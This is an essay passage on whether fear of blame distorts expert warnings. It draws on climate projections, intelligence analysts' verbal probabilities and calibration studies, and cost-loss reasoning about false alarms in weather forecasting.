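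A bigger gap is that the questions about blame covered only blame for warning. In the experiments, the policymaker alone knows of the threat and can stay silent without anyone finding out. Real experts often have colleagues, emails and published estimates that an inquiry could find after a disaster. The experiments are good evidence that people fear blame for false alarms, and more so when the danger is unlikely, but they do not show that this fear outweighs the fear of blame for a miss.

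### The reputation trap

In Caviola's experiments, the warner's reputation suffers when the danger fails to appear. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) describes a much earlier penalty, which begins when a scientist first takes a disreputable idea seriously. Huw Price, a philosopher of science who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls this a reputation trap. Scientists who study a disreputable subject risk their own reputations, so respected scientists avoid it. That leaves the subject to people whose evidence nobody trusts, and its reputation cannot improve even if they are right.

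Price's example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can happen near room temperature. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced it in 1989, and other laboratories failed to reproduce their results. Price argues that a failure to replicate justifies only a provisional rejection, which new results could overturn, but he says most scientists will not look at new results. Two senior Swedish physicists who proposed a mechanism for cold fusion reported that a journal had declined even to send their paper to reviewers.

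Price also describes betting a physicist friend dinner over which of two claims from 2011 was more likely to be true. An Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor, and a team of physicists called OPERA reported neutrinos that travelled faster than light. The friend thought the neutrinos less improbable because respectable scientists had done the work. Price thought Rossi's claim more likely, because faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn relativity, while Rossi needed only a new way to release energy that everyone agrees is there. The neutrino result turned out to come from a badly connected optical cable.

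Price accepts that in most of science, the normal process eventually sorts good ideas from bad ones. He worries that for catastrophic risks, this may happen too late. Such risks are new and rare, and there is little data on them, so the first person to identify one will have to speculate and may look like a crank. He and his co-founders hoped that Cambridge's reputation would make it safer to study neglected risks, including some he had thought looked "a bit flakey".

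Price's mechanism is plausible, but cold fusion is an awkward example of it, because it is a promised benefit rather than a danger and physicists may be right to ignore it. In 2015 Price wrote that fraud or a large measurement error was looking increasingly unlikely as an explanation of Rossi's results, yet physicists have not accepted Rossi's reactor. Price himself says that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. Checking them all would take a great deal of time, and a bad reputation is a crude but quick way to choose which to skip. If misses do great harm, that is a reason to check more of these ideas, but it doesn't help anyone choose which ones. Much of Price's evidence for the trap is his own experience with one subject, so we can't use it to estimate how often sound warnings get caught in it.

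### Hansen on sea level

Climate science offers a better test, because researchers have published projections that can be compared with what happened. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), NASA climate scientist James Hansen argued that scientists were reticent, after he had testified in a lawsuit that carmakers brought against California's air regulator. He had asserted that sea level was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen recounts that the carmakers' lawyer asked him to identify a glaciologist who publicly agreed: "Name one!" He couldn't, although he had sensed in conversations and emails that many were deeply worried.

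Hansen suspected that they had learned from what happened to John Mercer, who suggested in 1978 that global warming could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer, and he thought the cautious ones did better at getting research money. After Hansen himself published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and singled out that paper for criticism. A news report on BioEd Online also describes scientists who were uncomfortable with what they saw as Hansen's impatience with scientific caution.

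This is testimony from one man with a stake in the argument, and Hansen admits that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed. The glaciologists may also have kept quiet because they disagreed with him. They could have worried privately about the ice sheets while thinking that a rise of more than a metre was possible but unlikely. More recent estimates by Horton and Grandey put the chance of exceeding one metre by 2100 at 16% if emissions are high, and the chance of reaching 1.9 metres at 5%. Hansen's paper illustrated a much larger rise by supposing that melting ice sheets would add one centimetre in the decade from 2005 and twice as much in each decade after that, for a total of 5.11 metres over nine decades. He could not prove that the doubling time was right, but he found it almost inconceivable that the rise would not be measured in metres within about a century.

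Hansen could reply that reticence has lowered the recent estimates too. According to Rogers in *The Danger of “Reticence on Steroids”*, Hansen said in December 2025 that climate scientists were now suffering from "scientific reticence on steroids". But if every lower estimate counts as a sign of reticence, no estimate could show that Hansen is wrong.

He had a stronger complaint about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The panel noted that this range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because it could not evaluate them. Hansen pointed out that journalists took the range as a complete forecast and reported that the danger had shrunk. A coastal city would want to know about a one-in-twenty chance of a 1.9-metre rise, but a reader of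 that range would not have learned of it.

### Whether climate scientists understate or exaggerate

Many sceptics of global warming make the opposite charge, that climate scientists exaggerate to attract media attention and research money. They often quote the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who wrote that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios". The full passage describes a conflict between being effective and being honest, and Schneider hoped that scientists would be both. Hansen also thinks funding influences what scientists say, but he argues that it discourages them from giving warnings. His evidence for this is a handful of anecdotes.

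In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed comparisons of IPCC projections with later observations. The clearest underestimate was for sea level. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than the models had predicted, and the projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

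The IPCC's errors have gone in both directions. Its first report, in 1990, projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed. Temperature projections in the next three reports were roughly in line with observations. On hurricanes, the IPCC was slightly more forceful than a later group of ten experts. Brysse and colleagues conclude that the panel has leaned towards underestimates, and they found no evidence of systematic exaggeration in these studies. Their conclusion seems fair, although several of the comparisons use much of the same data over the same short period, and it covers only the IPCC. Some public predictions by other people that climate catastrophe would strike by a specific date have failed, and the charge of exaggeration fits those predictions much better.

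Brysse and colleagues call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They also suggest that scientists may fear accusations of alarmism, having seen the attacks on Schneider and others. Fear of attack leads to reticence, where scientists believe one thing and say another, and anonymity might help with that. But scientists who have absorbed the habit of restraint sincerely believe the lower number and would give it anonymously too.

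The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) was "unconvinced" by either paper, and argues that their examples show a preference for what scientists can quantify over what they can only describe. This explains the pattern of errors rather well, because the largest underestimates involved ice, which the models of the time handled badly, while the temperature projections held up. If fear of looking alarmist were the main cause, it might have lowered the temperature projections too, since these attract at least as much public attention. As with The Weather Channel's rain forecasts, a technical limitation can produce a bias that looks like a response to blame. But fear could still affect how scientists deal with such a limitation, because they choose whether to publish a range that leaves out the most frightening outcomes.

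Some scientists do worry about publishing very unlikely high estimates. Dirk Notz, a sea ice expert at the University of Hamburg, told the university's climate research group CLICCS (2023) that when scientists communicate such an estimate, there is a danger that "this might be the only number that is being quoted". Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, describe a related argument that reticence protects scientists' credibility by keeping them from crying wolf. Notz's remark is direct evidence of a pressure to leave out unlikely dangers, but he was talking about estimates that scientists do communicate. The campaigners Klein and Pearson (2026), in *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100*, urge the IPCC to "continue" reflecting extreme rises in its next report, which implies that it no longer leaves them out as it did in 2007.

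The IPCC's choice of words may still play down low-probability outcomes. It recommends calling such an outcome "unlikely" instead of saying there is "a small probability" of it. Both can describe the same odds, but "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that the outcome won't occur. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that the recommendation is a mistake.

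## The view that blame makes forecasters vague

An expert who fears ridicule can keep quiet, but an intelligence analyst usually can't, because a minister has asked for an assessment. The analyst can still write that a neighbouring army "may" attack, then claim to have given a warning if it does and to have said only "may" if it doesn't. Supporters of this view think fear of blame explains much of the appeal of *estimative language*, which means words such as "likely" or "serious possibility" used in place of a numerical probability. The fear should be strongest where analysts can be blamed for both misses and false alarms. Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for missing the attacks of September 2001 and then for reporting Iraqi weapons that nobody could find after the invasion of 2003, so an analyst who remembers both cases has reason to fear blame for overstating a threat as well as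 for understating it.

The word "may" doesn't fully protect a forecaster, though, because a hostile critic can choose the more damaging interpretation. After an attack, the minister can complain that "may" was no warning at all, and after a quiet year, that it caused an expensive alert. Vague wording protects its author only if readers interpret it generously, and experiments can test whether they do.

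### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

The best-known account of the problem comes from Sherman Kent, a historian who became one of the founders of American intelligence analysis. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) describes a March 1951 estimate of whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia. The analysts concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

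Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. They had worked over the text together and agreed on its wording, but they disagreed about how great the danger was. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered how many of the others had the same flaw.

The phrase let people who disagreed sign the same sentence, apparently without noticing that they disagreed. Nobody in this story was dodging blame. Vague wording is therefore useful to a committee even if readers would not blame its members for being wrong.

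Kent discusses blame later in the essay. When an estimate is difficult, he writes, analysts "consciously or subconsciously" look for an expression that seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". He gives "serious possibility" as an example. He also complains that "apparently", "suggests" and "reportedly" hide who is making the judgement. He thinks readers share the fault. If analysts replied that something was impossible to estimate, officials asked what they were paid for, or threatened to go to someone who knew less. So analysts wrote that something would probably happen "but only if" certain conditions held, and left out how likely the conditions were.

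Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that assigned odds to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 87% to 99%, "probable" 63% to 87%, "chances about even" 40% to 60%, "probably not" 20% to 40%, and "almost certainly not" about 2% to 12%. The table had no phrase for a 15% chance. They reserved "possible" for dangers whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility". Kent also admitted that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would give readers far too negative an impression.

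Some colleagues liked the table enough to pin it to the wall, others laughed, and some opposed it on principle. Kent calls these opponents the "poets", one of whom told him that he was giving language a bogus precision. The poets also argued that many readers were poets too, so a writer who chose each word with care might still be misunderstood. Kent accepted that point but deplored it. The rules were also hard to enforce, because no drafter would tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just written in broke them. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his colleagues. The CIA's later introduction to Kent's essay says that his efforts to put numbers on such judgements "did not prevail".

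A survey published alongside the essay suggests that the poets were right about only some words. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Among the analysts, 90% put "probably" within ten points of 75%. For "serious possibility", only 49% came within ten points of the most common answer, and the replies ran from about 25% to 95%. Analysts who wanted to be understood could therefore choose words with a widely shared meaning. For "may", 73% of analysts were close to 50%, but that figure could overstate their agreement, because Wark recorded anyone who marked a range as having chosen its midpoint. A person who thought "may" could mean anything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%.

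### What the official scales fix and leave open

Both the American and British governments eventually adopted something like Kent's table. The 2015 version of the US scale runs from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) through "very unlikely" (5% to 20%) and "unlikely" (20% to 45%) to "roughly even chance" (45% to 55%), with matching phrases for the upper half. Britain's "probability yardstick" leaves gaps between its bands. For example, "unlikely" covers 25% to 35%, and "realistic possibility", which sounds much like the phrase that misled Kent's readers, covers 40% to 50%.

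An author who keeps to these scales can't use one phrase for both a 20% chance and an 80% chance. But the American "unlikely" still covers both 21% and 44%, so an official who would act at 30% can't tell from the word whether to act. The phrases can also sound more reassuring than they should. The family with the feverish child wanted a phone call at a risk of 4.8%, and an official with the same threshold should act on every danger that American analysts call "very unlikely".

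Readers may not know the official meanings either. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the US scale on 924 people. On average, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time without a guide and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets beside the phrase. Offering a table of the ranges in a separate window made much less difference.

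Authors can also avoid using the scale. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the US agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election. The report included the official list of phrases, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Confidence is supposed to describe how good the basis for a judgement is, so you can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Readers could tell that the National Security Agency was less sure than the other two agencies, but not how likely any of them thought the claim was.

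### How much accuracy vague wording loses

Friedman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy forecasters lose when they replace numbers with categories. They used 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of its category and scored it again.

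The score was the Brier score, the squared penalty from the misreporting formula with equal weights on both sides, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance to a coup that doesn't happen. The penalty is 0.03², or 0.0009. If the forecaster writes only "we judge that there will be no coup", readers learn just that the chance is below 50%. Scoring that statement as 25%, the middle of the range, raises the penalty to 0.0625, about 70 times as much.

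The table gives the average increase in error. "Superforecasters" are the volunteers who scored in the top 2% in a given year.

| Wording | Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official US scale (2015) | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| "We assess", "we judge" | 2 | 31.4% | 562.0% |

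Most forecasters lose almost no accuracy when they use the official scale, so estimative language is not always harmful. The serious losses come from wording such as "we assess", which shows only whether a probability is above or below 50%. Superforecasters lose most because they often, and rightly, give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Their original errors are also very small, so even a modest increase in the penalty is large in percentage terms. For other forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts to seven equal bands slightly improved the median score, probably because it made some overconfident forecasts less extreme.

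The calculation makes verbal forecasts look better than they are, because it assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean the middle of its range. Surveys by Wark and by Wintle and colleagues show that readers don't. But the forecasters were volunteers answering questions about the next few months, so the percentages may not apply to professional analysts looking years ahead.

Vague reports also make it hard to learn from mistakes. Two American researchers, Stastny and Lehner, tried to score real intelligence reports by asking readers what odds each report implied. A commentary on their study, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, points out that the readers' answers closely tracked their own forecasts. The reports may have persuaded the readers, or the readers may have read their own opinions into the text, in which case the scores measure the readers'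 accuracy rather than the analysts'.

### Whether blame makes analysts underconfident

Fear of blame could also lead analysts who do give numbers to move their forecasts towards 50%. A forecaster who does this is *underconfident*, meaning that events they give a 75% chance happen more than 75% of the time, and events they give a 25% chance happen less than 25% of the time.

The misreporting formula does not produce this pattern, because unequal penalties push every forecast in the same direction. But even-handed critics can produce it if they especially resent confident mistakes. Suppose the penalty is the cube of the error instead of the square. A forecaster who believes p and reports r then expects a penalty of

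p(1 − r)³ + (1 − p)r³.

Setting the slope to zero gives the best report:

r/(1 − r) = √(p/(1 − p)).

The forecaster does best to report the square root of the odds they believe. A belief of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes a report of 75%, or 3 to 1. A belief of 10% becomes a report of 25%, and a belief of 50% is still reported as 50%.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts written between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten. 94% of the forecasts fell on the right side of 50%, but the analysts were underconfident. The correction that worked best raised the reported odds to the power of 2.2, surprisingly close to the power of 2 that the cubed penalty would require. It turned 7.5 out of ten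 into 9, and 2.5 into 1. This cut the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6, although Mandel and Barnes chose the correction using the same forecasts, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability partly explains the analysts' underconfidence. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and were more underconfident on subjects that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes also cite an earlier experiment in which accountability reduced people's overconfidence when they predicted other people's personalities. But if the analysts had just been playing safe, their forecasts should have bunched around 50%, and very few fell between 40% and 60%. A later study of 2,013 Canadian forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, also found underconfidence.

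A much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), points the other way. It surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries, who were studying at four defence colleges. They judged the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a probability of 90%, the statement was true 57% of the time. About two thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Using words instead of numbers did not make them more cautious, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

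Both results can be right, because the two groups had different tasks. Friedman's officials answered thirty to forty questions from memory, on subjects someone else had chosen, and faced no consequences for being wrong. The Canadians wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and had a manager review each forecast. They could also choose what to forecast. In one published example, they forecast that two countries were "very unlikely" to launch an offensive war within six months, and forecasts of that kind usually come true. According to a summary of Mandel and Barnes's findings in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time.

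So the contrast fits the blame view but gives it little support, because the groups also differed in other ways, any of which might explain the result. Mandel and Barnes argue against one such explanation, that the Canadians simply had easy questions. People are normally more overconfident on harder questions, but these analysts were more underconfident on them. Even so, the analysts' harder questions may have been easy compared with those in Friedman's survey.

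Friedman's study also shows that people can become more cautious without any threat of blame. He had some officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They then made less extreme estimates and scored better than the rest. A manager who keeps asking "are you sure?" could also make an analyst more cautious, even if the analyst doesn't fear blame.

American analysts face plenty of blame, but they are not consistently overconfident or underconfident. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation, in which US estimates started out quite overconfident and improved over time. The 99 forecasts that Stastny and Lehner studied were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. If accountability reliably made analysts timid, these results should look more like the Canadian ones.

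Underconfidence differs from vagueness, because an underconfident forecast of 75% can still be checked. Mandel and Barnes could not score roughly a third of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts they examined. Of the full set, 16% had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". About one in five of the rest had an ambiguous outcome, usually because the wording was too loose.

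### Whether vagueness protects the forecaster

The most direct evidence on blame comes from *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010), in which participants saw mock intelligence forecasts that gave either a single probability or a range. After learning what had happened, they tended to blame the forecaster less, and find the source more credible, when the forecast had given a range. An analyst who writes "1% to 10%" may therefore be blamed less than one who writes "5%". Readers might see the range as more honest about how little the analyst knew, or see its upper end as a warning.

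Even a range of numbers is much more definite than "may". *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, 2007) compared forecasts with and without numbers. In one experiment, 85 people read four forecasts of terrorist attacks. One contained only a written account of the evidence, and the others added a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%. Participants found the source about equally credible either way, but they thought the forecast without a number was slightly less useful and the attack it described more likely. An analyst who leaves out a low probability to avoid trouble may therefore cause more alarm than intended, and so attract more blame if nothing happens. However, the participants did not know the outcomes, so the experiment tested their first impressions of the forecasts and not whether they would blame the forecaster.

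Forecasters who give a low probability to an event that then happens can lose more credibility if they used words instead of numbers. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019) reports this result from two experiments that compared the formats after people had learned the outcome. Words preserved more credibility when the unlikely event did not happen, and the format made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

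A likely reason, which also counts against the IPCC's preference for "unlikely", is that readers reassured by the word feel misled when the event happens. A forecast of "a 10% chance" at least mentions that it could happen. "Unlikely" may therefore not protect forecasters of rare disasters from blame. "There is a serious possibility" draws attention to the event, so it might protect them better after a disaster but worse after a false alarm.

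Anecdotes from inside the agencies suggest that vagueness often fails as a defence. Rob Johnston, who started the CIA's programme for learning from past operations, gives an example in Statecraft's *How to Be a Good Intelligence Analyst*. When President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt fell in 2011, the White House complained that nobody had told it he would. Johnston says the agencies replied that they had been saying so for ten years but could not predict the day. A forecast with no date cannot be proved wrong, but the agencies were still blamed, and in Johnston's experience "it's always an intelligence failure and a policy success".

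If he is right, analysts have less reason to be vague than the theory suggests, because they will be blamed whatever they write. They may still believe that being vague helps.

### The analysts' defence

Analysts have a more respectable reason for avoiding numbers, which is that using them would mean claiming to know more than they do. Friedman and colleagues quote the US National Intelligence Council, which wrote in 2007 that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". They also quote the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction. He thinks the analyst is relying on "gut feeling".

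Bobby W. (2019) makes a related case in *The Limits of Prediction*, published in the CIA's journal. He writes that officials want the final score, when the best an analyst can offer is a scouting report on the other team. Analysts are good at extending present trends over short periods, but no method can predict when a trend will suddenly break. He wants them to admit this and describe several ways that events could go.

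This argument supports modest forecasts but does little to justify vague ones, because an analyst who knows very little can still say 50% or give a wide range. Bobby W. himself warns that a list of scenarios will only confuse officials if analysts haven't worked out how likely each one is.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, go further and argue that a range always implies a single number when somebody has to choose. Their example is the intelligence that President Obama received on whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Suppose a president would order a raid if the chance were at least 50%, and advisers say it is between 30% and 90%. A president who orders the raid is treating the chance as at least 50%, and one who calls it off is treating it as lower, so the president has to supply the number if the analysts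 don't. A range can still be useful for showing how much the estimate might change if the agencies had time to learn more.

In the rounding study, ordinary forecasters lost under 1% of their accuracy when the official scale grouped 60% and 70% together as "likely", so Lowenthal is nearly right about them, though wrong about the best forecasters. Barbara Mellers, who worked on the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern, but that coarse categories discard information from the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

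Analysts also worry that officials will take a number too seriously. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on national security professionals. Contrary to the analysts' fear, those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor forecasters. The defence of vague language therefore has some truth in it, though numbers are more of a risk for forecasters than for the officials they advise.

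### Telling motive from habit

Vague wording alone does not show whether its author was afraid of blame, careless or following house style. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. According to Friedman and colleagues, the general who wrote the report thought readers would take the phrase to mean "not too good", so he seems to have believed he was being clear. He was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

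Habit also explains why the same agencies can be too definite. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted words expressing likelihood in the main judgements of US estimates from the 1950s onwards. The most common was "will", which appeared more than 700 times. People who are afraid to commit themselves would be unlikely to favour that word, although "tensions will continue" is no easier to check than "tensions may continue".

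Two facts fit the blame view better. The Canadian analysts had numbers for most of their forecasts but left them out of the finished reports, so an inability to produce numbers does not explain the omission. They may, however, have dropped the numbers because ministers preferred prose. Friedman also writes that the US agencies have traditionally resisted keeping systematic records of their accuracy, on the grounds that the records could expose analysts to excessive criticism. This is close to an admission that fear of blame makes analysts vague, but it concerns record-keeping, and analysts could write vaguely for other reasons even if their agency feared being scored.

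The two explanations can also work together. If nobody ever punishes a writer for using "could", new analysts will copy it from old reports, and a word that once protected someone becomes ordinary style. An agency could separate the two explanations by having analysts write about the same questions and telling half of them that an inquiry will review their work by name. That half should use words like "could" more often if fear of blame is the cause, whereas both groups should write much the same way if the cause is habit. None of the studies described here has tried this.

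## The view that lopsided warning serves the public

Household smoke alarms go off when people burn toast, and Johnson (2013) points out that engineers make them that sensitive on purpose. A detector can't reliably distinguish burnt toast from the start of a house fire, so a design that catches every fire will also raise many false alarms. Supporters of the fourth view think public warnings should often work the same way. They agree that many forecasters lean towards false alarms, but they don't see this as a fault when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

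### The smoke detector principle

Randolph Nesse, who works on evolutionary medicine, named this idea the *smoke detector principle*. He used it to explain why people so often feel pain, nausea or panic when nothing is seriously wrong. These responses usually do much less harm than they prevent, so natural selection should favour bodies that produce them readily.

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. If running away burns 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Someone who runs from noises with a 1% chance of being a lion will run needlessly 99 times in 100. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he "could not at first believe" his calculations.

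Some noises are much more likely than others to come from a lion, so it doesn't follow that 99% of all flights will be false alarms. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse calculates the overall share of false alarms for an animal that hears noises of varying intensity, where predators usually make louder noises.

| Cost of an attack compared with flight | Noises made by predators | Harmless noises that trigger flight | Flights that are false alarms |
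|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 57.9% | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 91.3% | 89% |

Between the second and third rows, predators become rarer while the stakes stay the same, and false alarms rise from 50% to 89% of flights. If the animal could distinguish the two kinds of noise twice as well, that 89% would fall to 65%. A high share of false alarms can therefore come from rare dangers or poor evidence as well as from a low threshold. Nesse assumed all these numbers for illustration and could find no data on how well real animals' defences separate danger from noise.

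### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists use a similar argument, called the *cost-loss model*, which dates from the early twentieth century. David Richardson of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts derives it in *Predictability and economic value*. Suppose that protecting yourself costs C whether or not the bad weather arrives, and that you lose L if it arrives when you are unprotected. If the probability of bad weather is p, going unprotected costs pL on average. You should therefore protect yourself when pL > C, or

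p > C/L.

This is the warning threshold F/(F + M) with F = C, the amount a false alarm wastes, and M = L − C, the extra loss from a miss compared with having taken protection.

The ratio of C to L varies by user. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting system, treats ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. Forecasters still use this model to judge their work, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies it to forecasts of extreme rain. All these ratios are far below 0.5, so most warnings issued near the threshold will be false alarms, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

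Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the model to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help the shepherd boy, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding therefore costs $60 and an attack costs $600, so the boy should shout when he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. In the fable, the villagers stop responding after two or three false alarms, and then the wolf comes. Aesop's boy was lying, but an honest boy who was right one time in three would be right much more often than he needs to be for the villagers to benefit from responding.

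The model minimizes average losses, but people may care more about avoiding a ruinous month. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. In this example, a forecaster should warn on 8% of the harmless days, or about two a month, to minimize the average loss, but on 23%, or nearly seven a month, to limit the losses in an unusually bad month.

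Stephenson also shows that rarity alone doesn't justify frequent warnings. Forecasters usually get worse at recognizing events as the events become rarer. If precautions cost a fixed share of the loss, a forecaster who wants to reduce the average loss must eventually issue fewer warnings than there are events. The smoke detector principle works for house fires because an alarm does almost no harm compared with a fire, and because smoke is good evidence of one.

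### What blame can tell a forecaster

To set its threshold this way, a weather service must know what its users stand to lose, and Richardson says little is known about this. Supporters of lopsided warning can argue that blame supplies the missing information. Someone who loses a roof in an unannounced storm will complain more than someone who loses an afternoon to a false alarm. If people complain in proportion to the harm they suffer, a forecaster who only wants to avoid complaints will choose the threshold the public needs. The emergency managers gave NOAA this kind of information when they said that extra false alarms were tolerable.

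Nesse describes a similar process in animals. An animal that repeatedly meets a harmless cue stops reacting to it, while each narrow escape makes it quicker to flee. This process can go wrong in people who have a panic attack, because they often react as if they had met a real danger, which makes another attack more likely.

Whether blame is a good guide depends on whether it is proportional to harm, which the experiments on outcome bias didn't test.

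### Frequent warnings and false probabilities

Even if blame sets the right threshold, that justifies warning often but not inflating the probabilities. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) likewise distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. If you hear something coming towards you, it is safer to be ready too early than too late, but it is better still to estimate the arrival time accurately and then get ready early. People also cough a lot because coughing does much less harm than disease, so frequent coughing doesn't imply a misjudged risk.

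In *What is a good forecast*, Allan Murphy (1993) separates three ways in which a forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster really thinks, match what happens, and benefit the people who use it. An inflated probability doesn't match what the forecaster thinks, and it may not benefit even users who have good reason to be cautious. The Weather Channel's wet bias, for example, turned a 5.5% chance of rain into 20%. A raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 should cover the crop at either figure, so the exaggeration doesn't help. If forecasts of icy roads had the same bias, a council with a ratio of 0.125 would send out its gritting lorries when the true chance of ice was less than half its threshold.

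McKay and Efferson allow one exception. A brain might lack the resources to form accurate beliefs, and then a belief that errs in the safer direction is better than one that errs at random. This could justify biased beliefs in an animal, or perhaps in a forecaster with poor tools and little time. It is a weak justification for a weather service, because forecasters can generally correct biased probabilities, as Richardson explains.

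A forecaster with a low threshold for warning should also say what the threshold is. A commenter on *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* contrasts a boy who says there is a 5% chance of a wolf with one who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5%. Villagers who panic at the first boy have misunderstood him, but villagers have good reason to ignore the second, just as people ignore oversensitive car alarms.

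### People with different costs

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, defends frequent warnings on her site worldspiritsockpuppet. She argues that if losing a flock to an attack is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She thinks people are wrong to treat a single false alarm as shameful. One reader replied that people seem to refuse to prepare for a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure of it, which reverses Pascal's Wager, the argument that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a sacrifice.

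Another reply to Grace raises a harder problem, which is that no single alarm threshold suits everyone. In its example, a shepherd wants an alarm at a 1% chance of a wolf, while his neighbours want one only at 9%.

The usual answer in meteorology is to publish the probability and let each person decide. Richardson tested this on five-day-ahead forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain in a day. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. It gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6, and most of the ratios he lists are below 0.2. Probability forecasts served every user better and benefited many more of them.

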